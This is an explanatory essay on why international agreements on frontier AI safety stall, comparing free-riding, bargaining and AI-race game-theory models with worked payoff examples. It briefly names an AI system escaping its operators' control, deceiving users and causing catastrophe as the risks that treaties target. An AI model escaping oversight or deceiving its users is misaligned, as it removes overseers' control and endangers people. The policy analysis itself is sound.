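# Why international agreements on frontier AI safety stall: free-riding and disputes over who gains and who pays

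## What an AI safety agreement would contain, and why failure to agree is a puzzle

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems, but some of the harms that governments fear from them would cross borders. These include a cyberattack that an AI system plans and carries out, help with making a biological weapon, and a system that its operators can no longer control. An international safety agreement would commit states to common rules on how developers test, report and limit such systems. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, said in 2023 that states could best address such risks by cooperating, but very few binding commitments have followed.

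There are two main explanations for the failure to agree. One is free-riding, where each party wants to benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself, or expects the others to cheat. The other is distributional, where several agreements would work but each suits some parties better than others, and the parties hold out for the one they prefer. It matters which explanation is right because inspectors can detect cheating, but they are of little use if governments cannot agree on what to inspect.

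### The rules under discussion

Most proposals begin with an evaluation threshold, the test result or level of training compute at which a safety duty begins to apply to a model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. It is a rough guide to danger, since more compute has tended to produce more capable models. It is also practical to use because it depends on chips, which come from a few suppliers and which governments can count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals and found thresholds that differed by up to a factor of ten thousand: 10²¹ FLOP from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10²³ from Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI.

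National rules tend to set thresholds at or above the top of that range. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and South Korea and China use a reference point near 10²⁶, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Any such threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold.

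The alternative is to set the threshold by what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, deceive its users or help with a weapon. This measures the danger more directly, but the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who pointed out that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is a long way from enabling a novice to build a weapon. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about which kind of threshold to use.

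Compute reporting is a duty to disclose large training runs or large holdings of AI chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order. Incident notification is a duty to report problems quickly, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a system's escape from its operators' control. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report, and GCSP's commentary recommends a similar window internationally. However, a government can warn other states only about what it knows, and no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents to Washington, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on how the two powers might tame AI.

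Inspection means that outsiders check the models, the developer's security against theft, or its procedures for managing risk. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff visit nuclear sites, read documents and interview employees. An inspector who can examine an AI model's weights sees much more than one who can only type questions into it, but that deeper access worries security services. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to the other side. To reduce this risk, each country's institute could test the models developed on its own territory and the others could accept its results, but this requires a good deal of trust.

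Limits on training are the most far-reaching terms. Under Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models with more than 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. The higher limit is only two and a half times the level at which the EU's extra duties begin.

Lawyers also disagree about the form an agreement should take. Some propose a full treaty with its own agency. Others favour a framework convention, which states general obligations and leaves the details to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does. Sceptics who think ratification will take too long prefer voluntary codes and technical standards.

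The most important parties are the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. Other states have markets, rules or chip factories, and many poorer states care mainly about access to frontier models. Companies do not sign treaties, but they train the models and hold most of the information. They have also made voluntary commitments alongside the governments' talks.

As of late 2026, the existing agreements are thin. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for warning each other about incidents, both without enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. In November the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, but no written statement from the talks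 includes this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. No treaty requires the two leading powers to test frontier models before release, report training compute or admit inspectors.

### Two countries and two drafts

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, are considering two draft rules. Both drafts require outside testing and strict security before a company releases a powerful model, and they differ only in what counts as powerful. Draft 1 sets the threshold by training compute. Draft 2 sets it by tested capability, so it covers any model that scores above a certain mark, however little compute was used to train it.

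Suppose B has most of the advanced chips and trains very large models. Draft 1 would apply to nearly all of B's work. A has fewer chips and gets strong results from smaller training runs, many of which would stay under a compute line and would not escape a capability test. A therefore prefers draft 1 and B prefers draft 2, though each draft would leave both countries better off than they are today. (A and B are not stand-ins for China and the United States, whose real preferences would depend on the figures in the text.)

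Each outcome can be given a number that combines safety, cost and lost advantage as each government sees them. If both countries comply with draft 1, A gets 6 and B gets 4. If both comply with draft 2, A gets 4 and B gets 6. If talks fail, there is no rule and each gets 2, which is called the no-agreement outcome. A country may also sign and then cheat, for example by training a large model in secret and skipping the tests. If one country cheats while the other complies, the cheat gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, the rule has no effect and each gets 2.

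For draft 1 the possibilities look like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 6, 4 | 0, 8 |
| A cheats | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 6 by complying and 8 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 2 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does (8 against 4, then 2 against 0). So both cheat and each gets 2, although both would have done better if both had complied. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cheating is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone started to comply, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, because either country could raise its payoff to 8 by cheating alone. Draft 2 has the same problem, with the two countries' payoffs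 for mutual compliance swapped.

This is the enforcement problem, which is how to keep parties to terms they have already chosen. Under draft 1, cheating on a compliant partner gains A 2 points and B 4, so B, the country with the smaller share of the benefit, has more to gain from breaking the rule. The choice of terms therefore affects how hard the rule is to enforce.

Suppose the countries solve that problem with inspectors who catch every violation and a penalty that always takes 5 points from a cheat. If its partner complies, a country now gets 3 by cheating, while even the less favoured country gets 4 by complying. If its partner cheats, a country gets minus 3 by cheating too and 0 by complying. Complying is better in both cases, so both countries will keep whatever rule they sign.

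The two countries still have to sign an agreement. The Pareto frontier is the set of arrangements in which no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Draft 1 and draft 2 both lie on it, since switching between them only moves 2 points from one country to the other. The no-agreement outcome does not, because both countries would do better under either draft. (In the original table, one country's successful cheating also lies on the frontier, as nothing else gives the cheat 8. But no government would knowingly agree to receive 0 when it can get 2 without an agreement.) The bargaining problem is how to choose the terms of an agreement, which here means choosing between the drafts. If A insists on draft 1 and B on draft 2, they end up with no rule and 2 points each.

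Mutual cheating would have left them with the same payoffs, so someone who saw only those payoffs could not tell which obstacle had caused the failure. The failure is puzzling because A and B would each gain 2 points even from the draft they like less, yet either obstacle can leave them with none of that gain.

The distinction is older than the debate about AI. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that disputes over global communications, such as the allocation of radio spectrum, were mostly about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, not about how to escape an equilibrium that was bad for every state. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states in almost any field must agree on terms before they can begin to enforce them, and that bargaining and enforcement also affect each other.

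### When no deal would benefit both

Explanations based on free-riding and distributional disputes both assume that there is a deal each side would prefer to no deal. That assumption could be wrong in two ways.

A government may think frontier models are mostly harmless. Much of the value of either draft comes from averting danger, so such a government will see mainly the drawbacks. Some of these are serious even for a government that does worry about the risk. Bucknall and colleagues say rivals may hold back partly because joint safety work could improve the other side's AI or expose sensitive information. If A values both drafts at 1 and having no rule at 2, it will prefer no rule and refuse whatever B offers on thresholds.

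A government may also expect to win the race, in which case it values the drafts as before but values having no agreement more. Suppose A is confident enough to value having no rule at 8, the same as it would get by cheating on a compliant B, while B still expects 2. Neither draft gives A close to 8. A side payment from B (money, technology, access or a concession on another issue) would not change the result. The two countries' payoffs under either draft add up to 10, and B will not accept less than 2, so A can receive at most 8, which is no more than it expects without a deal. In both cases, no mutually beneficial deal exists, so the lack of agreement does not mean that talks have stalled. A's confidence could be mistaken, and two governments could each expect to win, but talks would still fail because governments act on what they expect.

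Some recent American statements fit this description. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

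It is also hard to say when such a race would be won. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit. A growing lead may make restraint easier, but the example suggests that it also raises what the leader expects to get without a rule.

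Still, speeches are weak evidence of what a government would accept. A party has a stronger bargaining position if it would do well without an agreement, so a government that wants good terms has a reason to sound indifferent. In the same speech, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that called for care. Opposition to global regulation also need not rule out a bargain with one rival. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. War on the Rocks' commentary makes the plainest case for a shared interest: both countries presumably want to win, and neither wants to stumble into a war that an AI system set off.

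That shared interest is most plausible for incident warnings and human control of weapons, which require little of either side. According to the same commentary, the September arrangements would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. Compute reporting, inspection and limits on training could do both. A government might well see a gain in the warnings and none in the limits, so we have to ask separately whether each kind of rule would benefit both sides.

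## The free-rider account: safety as a public good

The free-rider account treats safety as a public good, which is both non-rivalrous (one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from enjoying it). A stable climate meets both conditions. Fish in the open ocean are rivalrous because each catch leaves fewer for others, and a satellite network is excludable because its operator can lock out anyone who does not pay.

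Applied to AI, the argument has four premises. Every country benefits when any one of them makes its developers test and secure their models, because a disaster could cross borders. Nobody can exclude a country from that benefit, even if it has done nothing to help provide it. Testing and security take money and time. And no authority above states can make them contribute. So each country does best by leaving the work to others, and if they all reason this way, they end up with less safety than any of them wants.

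The free-rider account comes mainly from two works of the 1960s. One is Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal gets its full value, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedy was coercion agreed to by the people affected, but states have no such arrangement among themselves.

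Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. In a large group, one member's contribution makes little difference, so members will not contribute unless someone compels them or offers a reward that only contributors get. Small groups are more likely to act on a common interest. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from the shared good that it would provide the good alone.

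### Ten countries and a treaty

The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that a treaty no third party can enforce can achieve little when many countries share the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a simpler version of the model that requires only arithmetic.

Suppose ten identical countries can each contribute to AI safety, say by paying for thorough tests of their developers' models. Contributing costs a country 10 and gives all ten countries, itself included, a benefit of 3 each. Whatever the others do, a country is 7 worse off if it contributes, because it pays 10 and gets back only 3, so without a treaty nobody contributes and every country gets 0. If all ten contributed, each would receive 30, pay 10 and net 20.

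If the countries write a treaty, each first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to contribute, to maximize their joint payoff, while each outsider decides for itself. With k members, each member gets 3k − 10 if they all contribute. Three members would get −1 each, so they would not contribute. Four members would get 2 each, so they would contribute, and the six outsiders would get 12 each without contributing.

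In a treaty with five members, each gets 15 − 10 = 5, but a member that leaves gets 12, because the other four still find it worthwhile to contribute. In a treaty with four members, each gets 2, and a member that leaves gets 0, because the remaining three stop contributing. The stable treaty therefore has exactly four members. It produces a total gain of 80 (2 for each of the four members and 12 for each of the six outsiders), out of a possible 200.

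The size of the treaty depends on the ratio of cost to benefit. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a contribution divided by the benefit it gives each country. With the cost still at 10, three different benefits give these results:

| Benefit to each country per contribution | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten contribute |
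|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

If contributing is barely worthwhile even when everyone joins, the treaty needs every member, so each has a reason to stay. As the benefit of contributing grows, fewer members are needed, until two are enough to make the treaty worthwhile and the other eight can stay out. Barrett concludes that treaties come closest to full cooperation where there is least to gain from it. If AI safety is as valuable as its advocates believe, then under this model a few countries will contribute and many will free-ride.

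The free-rider model also contains a distributional dispute. Every country wants a treaty to exist but would rather be one of the six outsiders than one of the four members, and the model does not determine which countries join. If the countries decide in turn, the first six refuse and the last four have to join, so refusing early is an advantage. Even so, Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, regards dividing the burden as an easier problem than enforcement. He argues that as long as cooperation produces a total gain, states can compensate one another until everyone is better off, but that compensation does very little to make a treaty enforceable. Proponents of the distributional account dispute his claim that states can compensate one another in this way.

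A country can free-ride by staying out of a treaty or by signing it and breaking it. International lawyers have long observed that states mostly keep the treaties they sign. Abram and Antonia Chayes took this to mean that treaties need few sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply because the treaties they sign require so little of them. Barrett assumes that the Chayeses are right about compliance and shows that cooperation can still fail, since no rule of international law obliges a state to join. He adds that a threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving will also stop it from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider.

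This last result matters less for AI than it might seem, because Barrett's model assumes that every state can see what the others do. A threat that deters states from openly leaving a treaty may not deter them from training a large model in secret, which could go unpunished for some time.

A long list of signatories also doesn't show that a treaty has overcome free-riding. States can all sign an agreement that asks too little of each of them, and Barrett expects this when they negotiate by consensus and cannot enforce anything stronger. The Bletchley Declaration, which has many signatories but no binding duties, is consistent with this. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) argues that a treaty should change countries' incentives, for example by restricting trade with non-members, rather than just tell them how to behave.

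### Repetition and retaliation

Each country in the ten-country example chooses only once, but real governments deal with one another for decades, so they can punish free-riders. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made the best-known case for this kind of conditional cooperation. Under his favoured strategy, tit-for-tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. Robert Keohane applied the idea to international institutions, which can help states learn who has kept their word. Kenneth Oye's collection *Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1986) emphasised the number of players and the shadow of the future, or how much parties value later payoffs relative to present ones.

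Suppose the ten countries agree to contribute every year and to stop for good if any of them fails to. A country that cheats gets 27 in the first year, because the other nine still contribute, and 0 in every year after that. If it had complied, it would have received 20 every year. Cheating therefore gains it 7 in the first year and loses it 20 in every later year. It will comply as long as it values a payoff next year at about 26 per cent or more of the same payoff this year, which is a low threshold.

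That calculation assumes a short detection lag, the time between a violation and the others' response. If the others take five years to respond, the cheat collects 27 a year for five years before it loses anything. It will then comply only if it values each year's payoff at 76 per cent or more of the previous year's. A government that faces an election, or that expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years, might value future payoffs less than that.

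The lag can be long even when the violation is public. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) found to be against its rules. The EU planned to impose its own tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit in December 2003, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before then. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, counts this as a success for the WTO, but suspects that the long wait for retaliation made the violation attractive in the first place. A developer can train and release a new AI model in much less time.

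Having many players causes a different problem, because retaliation also hurts the countries that retaliate. If one of the ten countries cheats and the rest stop contributing for good, all ten get 0 a year instead of 20. They would all be tempted to forgive the cheat and start again, so a country that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat.

Barrett therefore looks for a punishment that the other countries would want to carry out. The best one he finds requires the cheat to contribute for a year while the others contribute nothing. With ten countries, each of the nine punishers gets 3 from the cheat's contribution but could get 20 by forgiving it at once. With five countries, each gets 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving. Punishing is the better choice only with four or fewer, since four cooperating countries net just 2 each. So four is again the limit, this time on how many countries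 could all cooperate fully. With two countries, the punisher always does better than it would by forgiving, and full cooperation can last if both are patient enough.

Other economists have found conditions under which coalitions can exceed this limit. Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad (2016) let signatories choose how long a treaty would bind them and found that large, long-lived coalitions were possible. Kovac and Schmidt (2017) obtained large coalitions without such commitments, in a model where a defection causes a costly delay before the next long-term agreement. Barrett's small numbers are therefore a reason for concern about treaties that lack such features, but they don't hold for all treaties.

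### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

The four premises fit some parts of AI safety better than others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that safety work uses private goods, such as chips, money and skilled staff, to produce knowledge that is largely public. Once a researcher publishes a better way to work out what is happening inside a model, any developer can use it. A company can keep such a method secret for a while, but researchers in the field tend to publish their work.

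The clearest public good in AI safety is the prevention of a global catastrophe. If careful testing prevents a model from helping someone release a dangerous pathogen, people in every country are safer, including those whose governments spent nothing on testing. The developer cannot charge them for this benefit. Markets are likely to supply too little of this kind of safety, as Blomquist and colleagues argue, because the developer pays the full cost and captures only part of the benefit.

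Developers have good reason to work on other parts of safety, such as reliability, without a treaty, because customers will pay more for a model that follows instructions and does not invent facts. A developer also has some reason to secure its model's weights, since it wants to stop rivals from copying its work. But if criminals stole a dangerous model, most of the harm would fall on other people, so the developer will probably spend less on security than those people would like. Free-riding is therefore most likely with precautions whose value customers never see, such as tests for rare disasters or a delay before release.

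Some safety work is easy to separate from general progress in AI, including incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and many tests. But research on making models do what their developers intend can also make them more useful, and so can better oversight. Blomquist and colleagues call this complication the "safety-capability paradox". A government may refuse to share safety work that also makes models more useful, even though sharing it would cost almost nothing, because it does not want to improve a rival's models. That government is excluding others from a good it has produced, which is not free-riding, so not every failure to share safety research is evidence for the free-rider account.

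The premise that no authority can compel contributions holds between states but not between companies in the same country, because their government can compel them. If American companies were free-riding only on one another, Congress could solve the problem without a treaty. An international agreement becomes necessary when a government fears that foreign developers will avoid contributing or that its own developers will move abroad.

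### Can one reckless developer undo everyone's care?

The ten-country example assumes that contributions add up and that each extra one helps by the same amount. Blomquist and colleagues describe two other possibilities. For a best-shot good, the greatest effort determines how much everyone gets. A mathematical method for proving that a system is safe might be such a good, because one laboratory's discovery could serve the whole world. For a weakest-link good, the smallest effort determines how much everyone gets. Careful developers might gain little from their caution if a careless one released a system that nobody could control.

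Weakest-link goods remove the temptation to free-ride, because a country that refuses to contribute eliminates the benefit for everyone, including itself. Suppose each of the ten countries gets 30 if all of them contribute and 0 if even one does not, with the cost still at 10. If the other nine contribute, the tenth nets 20 by joining them and gets 0 by refusing. A country that contributes still loses its 10 if another fails to, so it needs reassurance about the others more than it needs the threat of punishment.

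The eradication of smallpox had this structure, according to university lecture slides on Barrett's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016). While the disease survived elsewhere, eliminating it at home was not worth the full cost to a country. Once every other country had eliminated it, the last one gained by doing the same, because everyone could then stop using a costly and risky vaccine.

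A country that thinks the danger is exaggerated would break this pattern. If it valued success at only 5, it would refuse to pay 10. The other nine could persuade it to join by paying it a little over 5 in total, or about 0.6 each. But each of the nine gains 20 if it joins, so it could demand far more, and the countries would then be arguing over how to divide the gain.

How far AI safety is a weakest-link good depends on the danger. Suppose each careless developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With ten careless developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 per cent. If nine of them eliminate their share of the risk, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Their care removes most of the risk, even though the tenth developer is still careless. A developer's capability also matters, since a careless company with a weak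 model may be unable to cause a global disaster.

Uncertainty about the danger restores the temptation to free-ride. If everyone knew exactly how much carelessness would cause a disaster, a country whose effort would determine whether it happened would have a strong reason to contribute. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports a finding by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg that this incentive disappears when people do not know where that threshold lies. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation in their experiments became unlikely. Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would become uncontrollable, or how much testing would be enough to prevent that, so this finding probably applies to AI at least as well as to the climate.

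### A few developers matter more than the rest

The most serious objection to the public-good account, which Blomquist and colleagues raise themselves, is that it spreads responsibility too widely. Most of the danger may originate in a handful of countries, and calling safety a shared responsibility could excuse the leading developers and their governments. Barrett made a similar complaint about global emissions targets, which all countries are responsible for meeting together but no country is responsible for meeting individually.

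The objection also weakens the prediction that free-riding will defeat an agreement. The ten-country treaty fails to grow because each country is small and replaceable. If only the United States and China have to restrain their developers, neither can leave and rely on other members to keep the treaty going. In Barrett's own model, two patient countries can cooperate fully if each can see what the other is doing. On this reading, something other than the large number of states in the world must explain why the two have no treaty.

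A leading country might act alone. If one of the ten countries valued each contribution at 12 instead of 3, it would contribute regardless of what the others did, and the group would be "privileged" in Olson's sense. The United States or China might enforce safety standards mainly for its own protection and make everyone else safer as a result. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could also provoke each other into a race.

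The small number of countries that matter may grow. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, more developers will be able to build models that only the leaders can build today. An agreement between two governments would then cover a shrinking share of the danger, and the problem would become more like the one with ten countries.

For now, fear of falling behind may be a stronger reason for the two leading powers to hold back than the wish to save money. Blomquist and colleagues describe states that hesitate to invest in safety because a competitor might spend the same resources on offensive AI or economic advantage. Such a state would gladly pay for the tests if it could be sure of keeping up.

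## Racing for advantage: how AI race models differ from free-riding

A government is free-riding if it skips safety tests to save money, and racing if it skips them to get ahead of a rival. Both gain when others are careful, but the racer gains because a careful rival is slower and so easier to beat.

If an outside body paid for everyone's tests, contributing would cost each country in the ten-country example nothing and bring it a benefit of 3, so all ten would contribute. A racer would still refuse, because it does not want to lose the months the tests take. It might agree if its rival had to lose the same months, but a free-rider paying for its own tests would still rather save the money. Free-riding also gets worse as a group grows, whereas a race needs only two countries.

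Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines how likely a disaster is. Each team is therefore tempted to take a little less care than it would like. The model also implies that teams take more risk when they know too much about each other's progress and when more teams compete, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). But the 2016 model assumes that the harm from a disaster never exceeds the value of winning, an assumption that later authors changed.

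### Two countries and one prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model. Two identical countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk.

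Exactly one country gets there first and receives A. The other receives B, the benefit of using the technology once it spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country also imposes an expected harm, c, on both of them, from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

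Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 6, halfway between the two prizes. If only one accelerates, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, minus c, and the other expects 3.6, minus c. The table gives the results for a small and a larger catastrophe cost:

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7.4 for that country, 2.6 for the other | 5.4 for that country, 0.6 for the other |
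| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with acceleration taking the place of cheating. When c is 3, it is a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Mutual restraint is stable because a country that expects restraint gets 6 by holding back and 5.4 by accelerating. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that held back alone would get 0.6 instead of 3.

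A country that accelerates against a cautious rival improves its chance at the prize, and that improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 here. If this exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are locked in one if both believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. They do not try to measure whether that is so, and they note that the two governments may see the risks differently.

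The result also depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no further danger. Suppose the harm is 1 if one country accelerates but 4 if both do. Mutual acceleration then gives each country 2, less than the 2.6 it would get by holding back alone. Each now wants to accelerate if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other accelerates. This is the game of chicken, which has two stable outcomes, each favouring a different country.

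Repetition can make restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. If the countries know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. If they do not know, the threat of future retaliation can make them hold back, as it did in the ten-country example. An AGI race is unusual because AGI could arrive in any round and end the game before any retaliation.

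If both countries hold back until one accelerates, and both then accelerate for good, the first column of the table shows when cheating is worthwhile. A country that cheats expects 7.4 if AGI arrives in that same round and 5 if it arrives later, compared with 6 from continued restraint. Leaving aside what the countries gain before AGI arrives, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is above about 42 per cent. An agreement could therefore hold while AGI seems distant and fail as it approaches. A longer detection lag also makes cheating more attractive, because AGI is then more likely to arrive before the other side responds.

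Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain if, before AGI arrives, countries earn more at a steady pace than in a mutual race, and harder if a country can make large profits by accelerating alone. A company that wins customers by releasing its models sooner is an example of the second case.

### The trust dilemma

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe the AI race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and races only because it fears the other will. In *The Manhattan Trap*, as Roussel and colleagues summarise it, they argue that a race to superintelligence greatly increases the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states.

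The c = 3 column of the RAND example has this structure. The two readings therefore differ mainly over how large the shared danger is relative to the advantage of being first, which nobody can measure. The remedies also differ. A country in a prisoner's dilemma would cheat even on a partner it trusted completely, so it has to fear punishment to comply. In a trust dilemma, as with a weakest-link good, it needs reassurance that others will do their part.

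A country may need to be very confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. In the c = 3 column, holding back instead of accelerating gains a country 0.6 if its rival also holds back and loses it 2.4 if its rival accelerates. Restraint is therefore better only if the country thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to hold back. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could still race if each thought the other only 70 per cent likely to hold back. If c were 6, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

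A greater danger might not slow the race, according to Tan (2026) in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, the harm appears on both sides of each player's comparison between deploying and waiting, and cancels out. In the RAND example, once the rival has accelerated, a country does 2.4 better by accelerating too, whether c is 1, 3 or 300. Tan also finds that a larger potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

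Tan attributes the disagreement with the RAND model to timing. In that model, by Abraham and colleagues, countries choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and assume their rival will continue. Tan also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing. Both assumptions are pessimistic, and much of Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will continue. If a rival might stop when you stop, stopping changes the chance of catastrophe, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when you compare stopping with racing.

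### Leaders, laggards and the price of a pause

Competitors are rarely equally advanced in practice. Roussel and colleagues model a race to superintelligence in which one country has a lead, and ask when each country would pause. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be any multiple of that.

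The table shows how large that multiple must be before a country would rather pause. It uses their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. In the last two columns, the frontrunner's lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries pause.

| | Countries are level | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | any cost | 3.6 |
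| Pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Two equally advanced countries will race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. When one country is ahead, the two may choose differently. If both think a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and racing would add needless risk. The laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

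The case for a self-interested pause depends on the assumption that the cost can exceed the prize. If the cost could not exceed 1, as in the 2016 model, the evenly matched countries in the table would always race. The thresholds also depend on other assumptions. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30 per cent lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty does the same, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

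The model understates what countries would lose by pausing. It assumes that after a mutual pause someone still wins, safely and with the same odds as before, so it leaves out the years of lost benefits and the risk that a third country catches up. The evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe is also weak. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. These show that many people are worried, but not that any government considers the harm from a catastrophe to be more than 1.6 times the value of winning. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

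Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate, and the firms neither pay for it nor affect it. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

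No firm can free-ride on safety spending in this model, because no firm spends anything on safety. The firms may race anyway, since each earns more when it is further ahead. What they do depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, racing is stable and permanent joint restraint is not. Both firms make more money by racing than by keeping pace with safety, so they have no cooperation problem to solve, although the rest of the world may have one.
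- In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If the danger is high, restraint is stable and a strategy of always racing is not. A firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will.

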